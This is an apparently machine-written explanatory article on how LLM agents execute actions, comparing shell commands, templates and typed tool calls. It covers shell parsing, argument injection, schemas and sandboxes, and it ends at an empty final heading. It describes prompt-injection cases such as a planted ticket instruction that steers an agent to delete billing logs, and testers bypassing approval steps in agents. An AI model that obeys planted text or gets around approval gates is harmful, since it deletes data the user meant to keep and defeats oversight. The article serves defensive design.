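# How LLM agents execute actions: shell commands, command templates and typed tool calls compared

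## What are the three ways an agent can act on a system?

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model chooses actions on a computer and a second program, the harness, carries them out. The most familiar agents are coding assistants, which edit files and run tests; others answer support tickets or maintain servers. The model only produces text. The harness reads that text, works out which action the model has chosen, and has the operating system or a remote service perform it.

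The execution interface is the form in which the model outputs its chosen action. With shell generation, the model writes a command as free text, and a shell such as Bash or PowerShell interprets it. With a command template, the developer writes the command in advance and the model only fills in the blanks. With a typed tool call, the model names a function and supplies arguments that must match a declared schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields the function accepts.

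Deleting an application's log files once they are more than 30 days old can illustrate all three ways. The task is routine, an agent can do it through any of the three interfaces, and nobody can undo it without a backup.

### From the model's output to a running program

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out the old logs. The harness sends the model that request along with descriptions of the available tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". Its reply contains a block with a tool's name and arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. The harness extracts the arguments, runs the operation and includes the output in its next request to the model. The loop continues as long as the model's replies end in a tool request.

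Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code sandbox, run on the model provider's servers. The developer's application runs the rest, and the three interfaces differ in how it does this.

| Interface | What the model supplies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Shell generation | A line of shell text | A shell interprets the line and starts the program `find`, which asks the operating system to remove each file |
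| Command template | A directory and a number of days | The harness puts both values into a prepared command and starts `find` itself |
| Typed tool call | A directory and a number of days | A function written for this job looks for old logs and asks the operating system to remove each one |

In every row, the last step is a request to the operating system to remove a named file. The rows differ in how much interpretation the model's output goes through before that request, and in who wrote the code that interprets it.

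### What a shell does before a program starts

In the shell form, the model writes this:

```
find /var/log/app -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

At this point the command is fifty characters of text. `find` has not started, and it will never receive the line as written, because the shell processes it first. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, lists the steps, and GNU's *Shell Operation* gives nearly the same seven for Bash. The shell reads its input, breaks it into words and operators, and groups these into commands. It then performs expansions, replacing variable names with their values, embedded commands with their output, and filename patterns with the names of matching files. Next, it carries out redirections, such as sending output to a file, and removes them from the list of arguments. Finally, it starts the program,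 usually waiting for it to finish and collecting a number that indicates success or failure.

The quotation marks around `*.log` show why the expansions matter. Both the shell and `find` treat an asterisk as part of a filename pattern. The quotes stop the shell from expanding the pattern, so `find` applies it in every directory it searches. Without them, the shell first looks for matching files in its own current directory. If the only match is `server.log`, the shell substitutes that name, and `find` searches only for files called `server.log`. The command runs without an error but leaves most of the old logs in place.

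The Open Group lists fifteen characters, including the space and the newline, that a writer must always quote for the shell to read them literally, and fourteen more that need quoting in some circumstances. A model that writes shell text has to quote these characters correctly on every line.

The product of all this work is an argument vector, the ordered list of separate strings that a program receives when it starts. For the log command it looks like this:

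```
0  find
1  /var/log/app
2  -name
3  *.log
4  -mtime
5  +30
6  -delete
```

The list no longer contains the quotation marks or the spaces between words. On Linux, the shell passes this list to the operating system by calling `execve`. Ubuntu's *execve* describes the list as an array of strings and includes a small program that prints each string it receives on its own line. The operating system does not split the strings at spaces or look for patterns in them.

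`find` then applies its own rules. According to *find(1)*, the program's Linux manual page, the strings before the first one that begins with a hyphen are places to search, and the rest form an expression, which `find` evaluates from left to right for each file. Here the expression tests whether the name ends in `.log` and whether the file last changed more than 30 days ago, and deletes the file if both are true. If `-delete` came before the tests, `find` would delete each file before testing it.

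The effect of a shell command can also depend on earlier commands. Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes a setup in which the application runs each command in the same Bash process, so the working directory and environment variables carry over. AWS's *Shell execution* offers both this setup and a mode in which each command runs in a new shell that keeps nothing from earlier ones. The log command gives the full path of its directory, so the working directory doesn't affect it. If the command began with `find .` instead, which searches the working directory, the files it deleted would depend on what that directory was at the time.

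Shell text also lets an agent combine programs. GNU's *Deleting Files* shows a version of the chore in which `find` prints the names of old files and a pipe sends them to another program, which passes them to `rm` to delete. The pipe is a shell operator that connects two programs, while a single argument vector can start only one.

### The same command as a template

A command template starts where the shell's work ends. The developer writes the argument vector and leaves two places open:

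```
["find", DIRECTORY, "-name", "*.log", "-mtime", "+DAYS", "-delete"]
```

The model supplies `/var/log/app` and `30`. The harness inserts each value in its place in the list and passes the list to the operating system without a shell. If the directory is called `/var/log/my app`, the space remains part of the directory string. The model cannot add a second program or drop the age test, because it never writes those parts.

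It still has some influence over how `find` behaves, because the argument vector keeps the strings separate but doesn't control how a program interprets them. *find(1)* warns that `find` will treat a path starting with a hyphen as part of the expression, and recommends absolute paths for that reason.

Many programs instead store a template as one line of text, paste the values into it and pass the finished line to a shell. People also call this a template, but it behaves differently because the shell then applies all of its steps to the pasted values. In the worked example, "template" means the vector.

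### The typed form, and what a schema checks

For the typed form, the developer writes a function called `delete_old_logs` and publishes a description of it:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_old_logs",
  "description": "Delete .log files older than a number of days",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "directory": { "type": "string" },
      "older_than_days": { "type": "integer" }
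    },
    "required": ["directory", "older_than_days"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model answers with the function's name and the two values. Behind the description sits ordinary code, for instance in Python:

```python
def delete_old_logs(directory, older_than_days):
    cutoff = time.time() - older_than_days * 86400
    for path in Path(directory).rglob("*.log"):
        if path.is_file() and path.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
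            path.unlink()
```

The directory goes directly to file-system functions, without a shell or `find` running. These functions treat it only as a path, so a leading hyphen has no special meaning.

The drawback is that the developer now has to decide details that `find` had already settled and that have no single right answer. `find` ignores fractions of a day, so `-mtime +30` matches only files at least 31 days old, while the function above matches files as soon as they are more than 30 days old. `find` would also delete an empty directory whose name ended in `.log`, which the function would skip.

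A schema checks the form of a tool call's arguments. The one above requires both fields, allows no others, and specifies text for one and a whole number for the other. This check can happen while the model is writing. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model, token by token, to output the schema permits. In its example, a booking function needs a whole number of passengers. The restriction ensures that the function receives the number 2, where the model might otherwise send the word "two" or the digit as text.

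That guarantee has gaps. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* notes that the restriction cannot enforce a minimum or maximum for a number, so `older_than_days` would accept 0 as well as 30, and a call with 0 would delete almost every log in the directory. A developer can list the permitted numbers or, more sensibly, test the range inside the function. A refusal, or a reply cut short by a length limit, may also not match the schema. Even with every gap closed, the schema would accept a well-formed request to clear the wrong directory, because it has no information about which directory the user meant.

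Typed tools can run outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources, lets separate programs called servers offer tools to any agent that supports the protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. In the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the agent's side requests a server's list of tools, receives their names, descriptions and input schemas, and calls a tool by sending its name and arguments. Servers must validate all inputs and apply access controls, and the agent's side should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

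The protocol governs the message. What a server does with the arguments afterwards is up to whoever wrote the server.

### Where the boundaries blur

Anthropic's bash tool uses a typed call. The model's reply names the tool, `bash`, and includes a JSON object with a `command` field. That field contains free-form shell text, which the application passes to a shell, so the typed format doesn't change what runs.

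This pattern appears in more than one company's product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, with one field for a region and another for a complete database query. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for agents that work from images, with one mode for structured tool calls and another for free-form Python. The structured mode includes a tool named `execute_code` that runs Python in the same interpreter. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares shells with typed tools on office tasks, but the shell in one of its two benchmarks was itself an MCP server.

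A command template can also be mistaken for a typed tool call. A developer might implement `delete_old_logs` by inserting the directory into a command string and passing it to Bash. The tool list and the model's call would look the same, but the shell would interpret whatever the directory field contained.

The label on a tool is therefore a poor guide. A better test is what the model controls at the point of execution.

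| The tool as described | What the model controls when the action runs | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| `bash`, with a `command` field | A whole shell program | Shell generation |
| `execute_sql`, with a `query` field | A whole database query | Free text for a different interpreter |
| A tool that takes a program name and a list of arguments | Every string in the argument vector, but no shell syntax | Wider than a template, narrower than a shell |
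| `delete_old_logs`, built on a pasted shell line | Two values inside text that a shell interprets | A text template |
| `delete_old_logs`, built on file-system functions | Two values | A typed tool call |

By this test, the template in the worked example and the typed call are similar, because the model controls the same two values in each. The template passes those values to a general-purpose program with its own syntax, while the typed call passes them to code written for one job. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a restricted program that can act only by calling approved typed tools. This gives the model more control over the order and number of calls but adds no new kinds of action.

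Applying the test means reading the implementation, which may be impossible for a tool from someone else's MCP server. The server's own description of the tool is weak evidence. Model Context Protocol instructs clients to treat a server's annotations about tool behavior as untrusted unless they trust the server.

### Prompt injection, policy gates and sandboxes

All of this concerns what happens after the model has chosen an action. The choice itself can go wrong through error or through prompt injection, which is text that makes the model choose an action its user did not want. This text can appear in anything the model reads, such as web pages, emails and files, because the model takes in all of it as text, just as it does the user's request. For example, an agent clearing logs might read a support ticket containing a planted instruction to clear some other directory. If the model complies,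 a call to `delete_old_logs` with the wrong directory will still satisfy the schema. A narrower interface limits the actions a misled model can trigger, but it doesn't make the model harder to mislead.

Developers therefore put further controls around the model, such as a policy gate. This is code outside the model that checks each action before it runs and allows it, refuses it or escalates it, usually to a person. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gate is a set of permission rules that refer to tools by name, as Anthropic's *Tools reference* explains. A gate can also run on the network between agent and server. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol has put the tool's name in a header of each web request, so that a gateway can authorize the call without reading the message body.

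A gate can base its decision only on what it can parse. Anthropic's sample check for shell commands permits nine programs and refuses some common shell operators. The log-deletion command passes because it uses `find`, which is on the list alongside eight programs that read files or print text. Anthropic calls the check a "tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and names isolation as the real control.

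Isolation here means running actions in a sandbox, usually a container or virtual machine, where operating-system limits restrict the files, network and privileges they can reach. The gate checks a request before it runs, while the sandbox restricts the running program without having to interpret the command that started it. If the sandbox lets the agent write only to `/var/log/app`, an attempt to delete files elsewhere fails, regardless of how the model phrased the request or which interface it used. The agent can still delete yesterday's logs in `/var/log/app`, because its write access there includes deleting files.

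### Four questions to ask of an interface

Gates and sandboxes can be used with any of the three interfaces, but the choice of interface affects how well they work. Answering four questions about each interface shows the differences.

The directory name may come from a ticket, a configuration file or another program's output. If characters in that name can do more than identify a directory, the data can change the action.

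An administrator might want a rule that forbids deleting any log less than 30 days old. A gate can enforce that rule only if it can reliably find the age limit in the model's output and the program will apply that same limit.

After an incident, someone will read the audit log to find out what ran, which files were deleted and why. The log entry may record the model's request, the command that reached the operating system or the list of deleted files. These can differ because software between the model and the operating system can change a call before the program starts.

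Before approving the deletion, a cautious user would want to see which files it will remove. Some programs can list them without deleting anything. For others, the only way to learn the action's effects is to run it, preferably on a copy.

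## How can untrusted text change a shell command or a filled-in template?

Text in a support ticket can make a log-clearing job go wrong in two ways. Through prompt injection, it can change which action the model chooses, before the model has written anything. Or the model can choose the action the user wanted, but a character in the directory name taken from the ticket changes how the computer carries it out.

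A space in a path can change what a shell command does, even when nobody has planted malicious text and the model has understood the request. Suppose the model writes a `find` command to delete an application's old logs from `/var/log/my app` but leaves the path unquoted. The shell splits the path at the space, so `find` searches two places, `/var/log/my` and `app`. Usually neither exists and the command fails, but if `/var/log/my` belongs to another application, the command deletes that application's old logs.

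Developers can prevent most failures of this later kind by keeping data out of the part of a command that is interpreted as syntax, but they have only partial defences against prompt injection. Prompt injection can also cause the later kind of failure, when planted text leads the model to fill a blank with a string that alters the command.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of the mistakes that make software vulnerable. *CWE-78* covers command injection through a shell, in which the shell treats data as command syntax. *CWE-88* covers argument injection, in which a program treats data as one of its own options. Argument injection belongs to a broader class, *CWE-77*, which covers special characters that software fails to neutralise before they reach a command. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List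 Insights* (2025), command injection through a shell ranks first among the weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit, and ninth in the general list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

### Why no later step can separate data from syntax

In an ordinary program, the code that builds a command keeps outside input separate from the text the developer wrote. If the developer wrote `find` and a user supplied the directory, the directory stays in its own variable until the code adds it to the command. The code can quote or reject the value before adding it.

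With shell generation, the model does the joining, and nothing in the line it writes marks which characters it copied and which it composed. Take this command, which prints files:

```
cat draft notes.txt
```

A shell reads an unquoted `draft notes.txt` as a request for two files, `draft` and `notes.txt`. The user may have wanted those two files, or the ticket may have mentioned a single file called `draft notes.txt` and the model left out the quotation marks. The line is the same in both cases, so software that receives only the line can work out what the shell will do but not what the line was supposed to mean. Filters that inspect command text before it runs have the same limit. For example, the filter described in *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) receives the command and some facts about the file system, but not the user's prompt or the conversation.

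The harness cannot repair the line by adding quotation marks either. Quoting the whole line would make the shell look for a program named `cat draft notes.txt`. Quoting each word separately would disable the pipes and filename patterns that the model included on purpose, and `cat` would still receive `draft` and `notes.txt` as two filenames.

### What each step of the shell does to a value

After a shell divides a line into words, it expands them in the order The Open Group specifies. It first replaces home-directory abbreviations, variables, embedded commands and arithmetic in one pass from beginning to end. It then splits some of the results into separate words, expands filename patterns, and finally removes the quotation marks.

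Quotation marks determine which of these steps apply to a piece of text. Single quotes make every character between them literal. Inside double quotes, the dollar sign, the backquote and the backslash keep their special meaning. The program `echo`, which prints its arguments, shows the difference. `$(date)` is a command substitution, which the shell replaces with the output of the program `date`.

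| Line | What `echo` receives |
|---|---|
| `echo '$(date)'` | One string, the seven characters `$(date)` |
| `echo "$(date)"` | One string, the current date and time |
| `echo $(date)` | Six strings: weekday, month, day, time, time zone and year |

The last two look almost identical on the screen. In its traditional format, `date` pads a single-digit day with an extra space, so 5 December appears as `Dec  5`. The quoted version keeps both spaces. In the unquoted version, the shell splits the output at the spaces and discards them, then `echo` puts one space between the strings it receives.

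A single-quoted shell string cannot contain a single quote, so an apostrophe in somebody's name can change the structure of a command. In `echo 'Ann's logs'`, the apostrophe ends the quotation after `Ann`, and the mark after `logs` opens a new one that never closes. The shell then waits for more input or reports an error.

Word splitting applies only to the results of expansions. The usual separators are the space, the tab and the newline. In this example the first line stores a path in a variable and the other two use it:

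```
logdir='/var/log/my app'
ls $logdir
ls "$logdir"
```

The second line runs `ls`, which lists files, on `/var/log/my` and `app`. The third runs it on the one directory that the user has. Storing an extra pair of quotation marks inside the variable would not fix the second line, because the shell removes only the quotation marks in the original line. It would treat the stored ones as ordinary characters, so `ls` would look for two files with a quotation mark in each name.

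The shell expands filename patterns after it splits text into words, and both steps can change a command. Wheeler (2010), in *Filenames and Pathnames in Shell*, gives the example of `cat $(find . -type f)`, which people write to print every file under the current directory. If a file is named `a b`, the shell splits the name in two. If a name contains an asterisk, the shell treats it as a pattern and may replace it with the names of other files. Unix-like systems allow any byte in a filename except the slash and the null character, so names can also contain newlines and other characters with a special meaning to the shell.

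Under the standard, the shell does not search the result of a command substitution for further substitutions or variables. If `note.txt` contains the text `$(date)`, then `echo "$(cat note.txt)"` prints those seven characters and never runs `date`. The shell treats a variable's value the same way. If the variable is in double quotes, the shell preserves every character of the value. Without the quotes, splitting and filename patterns can alter the value, but it still cannot start a command of its own.

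How many of the shell's steps a value goes through therefore depends on when it enters the line. A value inserted during expansion goes through two at most. The shell applies all of them to anything already in the line when it starts reading, which includes everything a model writes when it generates a shell command.

### Templates that paste values into a line

The same is true of a value that the harness pastes into a text template. Here is a harmless template, with `NAME` marking the gap:

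```
echo "Report for NAME"
```

If the gap is filled with `Ann`, the command prints a heading. But `$(date)` makes the shell run `date`, a program the developer never mentioned, and the command prints "Report for" and the current date. The developer's double quotes don't prevent this, because command substitution works inside them. Single quotes would stop the substitution, but a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, would then break the template.

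MITRE illustrates the general case with an application that runs `nslookup`, a program that looks up internet addresses. The application adds a host name supplied by an outsider to the command and passes the combined text to `system()`, which runs it in a shell. The outsider cannot prevent `nslookup` from running, but if the application lets through a character that separates commands, they can add another command after it. The template determines only which program runs first, though the developer probably assumes it prevents any other program from running.

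A developer can make pasted templates safe by quoting each value with a function written for that shell, such as PHP's `escapeshellarg()`. But someone has to quote every value in every template, and missing one allows injection again. The harness can't do this in shell generation, because it never holds the values separately.

A sturdier repair uses the rule about expansions. The developer starts a shell with a fixed script and hands over the value as a separate parameter:

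```
["sh", "-c", 'ls "$1" | head -n 5', "sh", DIRECTORY]
```

The shell parses the script before it replaces `"$1"` with the directory name, and it keeps the name's characters unchanged, so the name cannot add another command. The template can still use its pipe, which here limits the listing to five lines. The protection fails if something interprets the value a second time, as when a script passes it to `eval`, which runs text as a command.

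### Templates that pass an argument vector

Most templates need no pipe and can run without a shell, as the log-deletion template does. Nothing between the harness and the program then treats a dollar sign, a semicolon or a space as special. For example, `["echo", "Report for $(date)"]` prints `Report for $(date)`. The value also stays within its own argument, because the harness has already set the number of arguments. This prevents command injection, and MITRE rates the approach as highly effective.

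This protection has two exceptions. First, some programs pass their arguments to a shell. For example, `ssh`, which runs commands on other machines, joins its arguments into one line for the remote shell, so all the earlier problems return. Second, Windows gives a new program a single string and leaves the program to split it. A harness on Windows therefore depends on its software library to join the arguments in a way that lets the receiving program recover the originals.

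Argument injection survives even where neither exception applies. Suppose a directory contains three files, `-l`, `april.txt` and `may.txt`, and someone types `ls *` to list them. The shell replaces the asterisk with the three names, and `ls` receives this:

```
0  ls
1  -l
2  april.txt
3  may.txt
```

The output shows sizes, dates and permissions for April and May but doesn't list a file called `-l`, because `ls` interprets `-l` as the option for a long listing. The shell correctly passed each filename as a separate string. The same thing happens when a harness skips the shell and runs `["ls", NAME]`, if the model supplies `-l` as the name.

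A program can mistake a filename for an option because both reach it as the same kind of string, distinguished only by the option's leading hyphen, according to the documentation for ShellCheck, a program that looks for errors in shell scripts. The hyphen is a convention that The Open Group (2013) includes in its guidelines for writing programs, along with a rule that options should come before other arguments. According to GNU's *Common options*, GNU's versions of the standard Unix programs normally accept options anywhere in the list and act as if the options had come first. A file named `-l` would therefore have the same effect at the end of the list as at the beginning.

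The consequences depend on the program. Wheeler mentions a file named `-n`, which makes `cat *` number the lines it prints. ShellCheck gives an example closer to log cleaning, in which someone runs `rm *` to delete everything in a directory that contains a file named `-f`. `rm` treats the name as an option, leaves the file in place and reports success. An agent that relied on that result would tell its user that the directory was empty.

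Checks that block shell syntax can still let through text that a command reads as an option. In the example program in MITRE's entry, a function accepts a filename only if it consists of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. This excludes every character a shell could act on, as well as the slashes and dots that could lead to other directories. But the function still accepts a name that begins with a hyphen, which can make the program list the whole directory tree instead of one file.

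### Where the log-deletion template is exposed

In the log-deletion template, the blank for the age is less exposed than the blank for the directory because of its position. The age follows `-mtime`, which always takes the next string as its value, and the developer has put a plus sign in front of the blank. `find` therefore treats whatever the model supplies as an age or rejects it as malformed.

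The directory has no such protection. `find` has a test called `-empty`, which matches empty files. If a directory had that name, `find` would parse the string as a test, leaving no directory to search. It would then default to the current directory, as GNU's *Starting points* explains, and delete the empty old logs there. The deletion would happen in the wrong part of the file system even though every string in the vector is intact and in its proper place.

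Programs that follow the usual conventions offer a simple defence by treating every string after the separator `--` as an operand, even if it begins with a hyphen. `sort -r` sorts its input in reverse, while `sort -- -r` sorts the contents of a file named `-r`. According to GNU's manual for `rm`, every program that reads its options with the standard `getopt` function accepts this separator.

The `--` separator doesn't work with `find`. GNU explains that `find` treats a directory name with a leading hyphen as part of the expression, with or without the separator. `echo` also ignores the convention, and the POSIX manual page for `test`, which LinuxReviews reproduces, forbids `test` to follow it. In many programs, a lone hyphen after the separator still means "read from standard input" rather than a file of that name.

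Wheeler also advises against relying on the separator because people forget it. They would have to include it in every command, and in his view they never have. This objection is weaker for templates, because a developer writes the vector once and the harness reuses it thousands of times. It applies in full to shell generation, where the model has to include the separator on every line and account for programs that ignore it.

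Wheeler prefers to put `./` in front of filenames. The path `./-l` refers to the same file as `-l` but no longer starts with a hyphen, so it works with every program, including `find`. An absolute path also works because it starts with a slash. The `-files0-from` option also lets `find` read its starting points from a file. GNU calls this generally safe but warns that other versions of `find` may lack the option.

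A `./` prefix only makes sense for paths, because it would change the value of a search term, host name or user name. Even for paths it can have side effects. According to ShellCheck, the archiving program `tar` would store the prefix as part of every filename, so it recommends the separator there. A developer can often put a search term in a safer position. For example, `grep`, which searches files for text, has an option `-e` whose value is the text to look for, so a leading hyphen in the text causes no confusion in `["grep", "-F", "-e", TEXT, "./notes.txt"]`. Without the `-F`, `grep` would read the text as a search pattern in which a full stop matches any character. This is neither command injection nor argument injection, but the value would still do more than the developer intended.

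### Checking values by type

The remaining defences apply to the value itself. MITRE recommends converting it to the type the program expects, checking that it falls in the permitted range, and accepting only values known to be good. A list of forbidden characters will probably miss something, especially if the code's environment changes later. The software should also convert a value to its standard form before checking it, because a check that catches one spelling may miss another.

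How well this works depends on the type. A number of days is easy to check, and an internet address has a strict grammar that doesn't allow spaces or a leading hyphen. Filenames are hard because they can contain nearly any character, so a strict rule will reject some files that users have. For example, MITRE's corrected check requires a letter, digit or underscore followed by at least one more character, so it rejects every file with a one-character name.

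Type checks work best when the developer has also fixed the options. A program such as `find` has dozens, and a check that lets the model choose among them has to account for what each does, alone and in combination. A template that fixes them leaves only the values to examine. The log-deletion template could look like this in Python:

```python
def old_log_command(directory, days):
    path = os.path.realpath(directory)
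    days = int(days)
    if not 30 <= days <= 3650:
        raise ValueError("age out of range")
    return ["find", path, "-name", "*.log",
            "-mtime", f"+{days}", "-delete"]
```

`realpath` turns its input into an absolute path, so the first character is always a slash. A directory called `-empty` becomes something like `/srv/agent/-empty`, and if no such directory exists, `find` reports an error instead of searching somewhere else. `/var/log/my app` keeps its space. The function converts the age to a whole number and stops if it can't or if the result isn't between 30 and 3,650.

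Like a typed tool's schema, the function still accepts a well-formed path to the wrong directory.

### How one security firm ranks the defences

The security firm Trail of Bits audits AI agents that run commands on their users' machines. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* reported that pre-approved commands had let its testers get around the human approval step in three popular agents. (RCE stands for remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run programs on someone else's machine.)

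Trail of Bits ranks sandboxing first among the defences. It ranks the facade pattern second, in which a separate handler for each tool validates the model's input, builds the command with an argument separator, and runs it without a shell. The function above is a facade that uses an absolute path instead of the separator. The firm ranks a list of programs that the agent may run without asking last, and considers this approach fundamentally flawed without a sandbox. The nine-program check in Anthropic's documentation is an example of this approach.

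The firm based the ranking on its experience in audits, without a measured comparison. It ranks the defences by how much harm they prevent, which is different from how well they prevent injection. A sandbox comes first because it limits the damage when another check misses something, even though it can't stop a value from being read as a command-line option. A malformed command can still destroy files inside the sandbox, so a developer has reason to use a facade there too.

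### A security system that fills in the commands itself

The most complete published example of a template design for agents comes from a setting where much of the input is hostile. Large organisations employ security teams to watch alerts from their computers, and the alerts quote log lines that attackers can partly write. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, describe a system in which a language model reads such alerts and proposes a response. (SIEM systems collect security alerts from across an organisation, and XDR systems detect attacks and respond to them on the affected machines.)

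The model cannot write commands. It chooses from six intents:

- block an IP address
- kill a process
- quarantine a file
- delete a file
- disable a user
- run a custom script from a template

With each intent, the model supplies the necessary values, such as an address, a process number or a filename. A central program, the manager, then looks up the template for the operating system and fills it in. For instance, blocking an address takes a different command on Linux, Windows and macOS, but the model doesn't need to know any of them.

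Before a command leaves the manager, it must pass three checks. The intent must be one of the six. Every argument must match the pattern for its type, such as the strict grammar of an IP address. The finished command must start a program on a short list and contain no characters with a special meaning to a shell. Small programs on the monitored machines run the commands that pass.

An attacker can still influence the choice of intent and the values but, as Koutidis and colleagues put it, "never command syntax". The claim is sound for addresses, because no string that matches the address pattern can contain shell syntax or begin with a hyphen. For filenames, more depends on the implementation. The paper describes substituting values into a command line but doesn't specify whether a shell interprets the result. If one does, only the scan for special characters prevents a filename from injecting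 a command. If the manager passes an argument vector, the scan is an extra safeguard, and the larger risk is that a program will read a filename beginning with a hyphen as an option.

A separate component uses a language model to screen incoming text for prompt injection. It caught 189 of 200 adversarial inputs, compared with 50 for the same model without the screening, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. Screening raised the median call time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The adversarial inputs came from public collections of requests that a model ought to refuse, wrapped to look like log entries, so they only roughly represent text that tries to misdirect a security response. The limits on the model's output are meant for inputs that get past the screening, as 11 did in this test.

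Koutidis and colleagues then ran the system live, with a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model, against three simulated attacks. The 54 alerts led to 41 action records.

| Simulated attack | Alerts | What the model proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated guessing of passwords | 26 | Block the attacker's address, 36 times | Right action, right target |
| A program that gives an attacker remote control | 14 | Kill a process, once | Right action, wrong target |
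| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | Block the attacker's address, 4 times | Wrong action; the account stayed enabled |

Of the 41 proposals, 36 were correct, but all 36 came from the same simulated attack. The other two simulated attacks produced 28 alerts and no fully correct responses.

In the wrong-target case, the model took a value from a general field of the alert instead of the process number in the log. According to the paper, the argument check rejects such a value and would not have sent the command. However, the system was running in a mode that required manual approval for everything, so all 41 proposals waited for a person and the system dispatched none of them. Even if all three checks had failed, no command would have reached a machine. The paper's conclusion that the design kept both kinds of error contained therefore rests on how the checks work and was not confirmed by executing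 any commands.

The four wrong choices would have passed every check, because blocking an address is on the list of intents and the address was valid. The list did keep the model from doing anything more drastic, and blocking an attacker's address does no harm. But the paper also credits the argument check with stopping attacks that turn the system against an innocent machine. A pattern for addresses cannot do that by itself, because the innocent machine's address also matches it.

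The live test contained few injection attempts. The paper mentions one alert with planted instructions, to which the model responded correctly. The model proposed only to block addresses and kill one process, so the test never produced a filename, the hardest type of value to check.

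## What injection risk remains with typed tool calls?

The typed version of the log job passes the directory straight to file-system functions, so neither a shell nor `find` parses it. This removes command injection and argument injection, the two ways a value could change a shell command or a template. Prompt injection remains, because it acts on the model before the model produces the call. Typed calls therefore eliminate only some kinds of injection, and even that depends on how the developer wrote the tool.

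### How software enforces a schema

After the model writes a call, a validator compares the call's fields and types with the schema. It also checks any minimum, maximum or list of permitted values the schema sets, so a minimum of 30 on `older_than_days` would stop a call that sets it to 0. If a check fails, the harness usually returns the error to the model, which tries again.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a reply that fits the schema. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

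Suppose the model is about to generate the value of `older_than_days`. It assigns a probability of 60% to the token `30`, 20% to `7`, and 20% to a quotation mark that would begin a word such as "thirty". The schema requires a whole number, so constrained decoding rules out the quotation mark. The other two probabilities rise to 75% and 25%, which keeps the odds of 30 over 7 at three to one. If a planted sentence has already made the wrong number more likely than the right one, constrained decoding leaves it more likely.

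A required field can also hide a gap in the request. A user who says "clear the old logs" has not named a directory, but any call the model makes must contain one. If the model guesses the directory, the call still passes the check.

The tightest schemas list every permitted value:

```json
"directory": { "enum": ["/var/log/app", "/var/log/web"] },
"older_than_days": { "enum": [30, 60, 90] }
```

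This tool accepts only six calls, so a developer can review each one and decide whether it would be tolerable if made at the wrong moment. A free-text directory field would allow too many calls to review this way.

### A valid call to the wrong directory

Suppose a user wants the application's old logs cleared, but a sentence planted in a support ticket leads the model to choose the billing system's logs. With the original schema and its free-text directory, the model can output this call:

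```json
{
  "name": "delete_old_logs",
  "arguments": {
    "directory": "/var/log/billing",
    "older_than_days": 30
  }
}
```

The call fits the schema, so the function runs and deletes every billing log more than 30 days old.

The same call would have been correct if the user had asked for the billing logs to be removed. Whether it is correct depends on the user's request, which is not part of the call. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general point with a document that tells its reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only something to report if the user asked for a summary.

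Chang and colleagues also distinguish injections that change which tools an agent calls from those that change only the content of its calls. The wrong directory is an example of the second kind, which is harder to notice because the agent still calls the expected tool. A planted sentence could also make the agent call another tool on its list, such as one that sends email.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that accepts typed requests from a fixed list of operations, so its policy gate never has to parse shell syntax. The paper still assumes an attacker who can submit well-formed requests that look harmless. Rules about argument values can refuse some of these requests, but only if someone foresaw which values would be wrong.

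### Fields that carry another language

A schema that declares a field as text doesn't specify what will later read that text. If a database reads it, the field can hold a whole query, as in the `execute_sql` tool from the MCP specification.

The developer can shrink such a field by writing the query in advance and leaving a marked place for one value:

```
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE customer = ?
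```

The database receives the query and the value separately, so it treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as part of the name. If the tool's code pasted the name into the query text instead, the apostrophe would end the quoted string early, as it does in a shell.

Web addresses are less obviously a language, but they can carry data as well as locate a page. If a model calls a tool named `fetch_page` and sets its only field, `url`, to `https://example.com/search?q=old+logs`, the request sends the words "old logs" to the machine at example.com. A model that controls the whole address chooses both who receives the request and what data goes with it, so it can use a page-reading tool to send text out. A narrower tool would always use the same site and accept only a page number.

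Paths have their own syntax, in which two dots mean the parent directory, so a path can begin with `/var/log/app` and still lead to `/var/log/web`. The function therefore has to resolve the path, as the log-deletion template does, before comparing it with the permitted directory.

The hardest case is a field meant for ordinary prose, such as the body of a message. No grammar can separate safe messages from malicious ones, and the recipient may be another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives the example of text planted in a database. The text reaches the agent that queries the database, then the agent that coordinates the work, and both receive it as tool output. Every call along the way can match its schema even when a text field contains the planted instruction.

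### Code behind the schema

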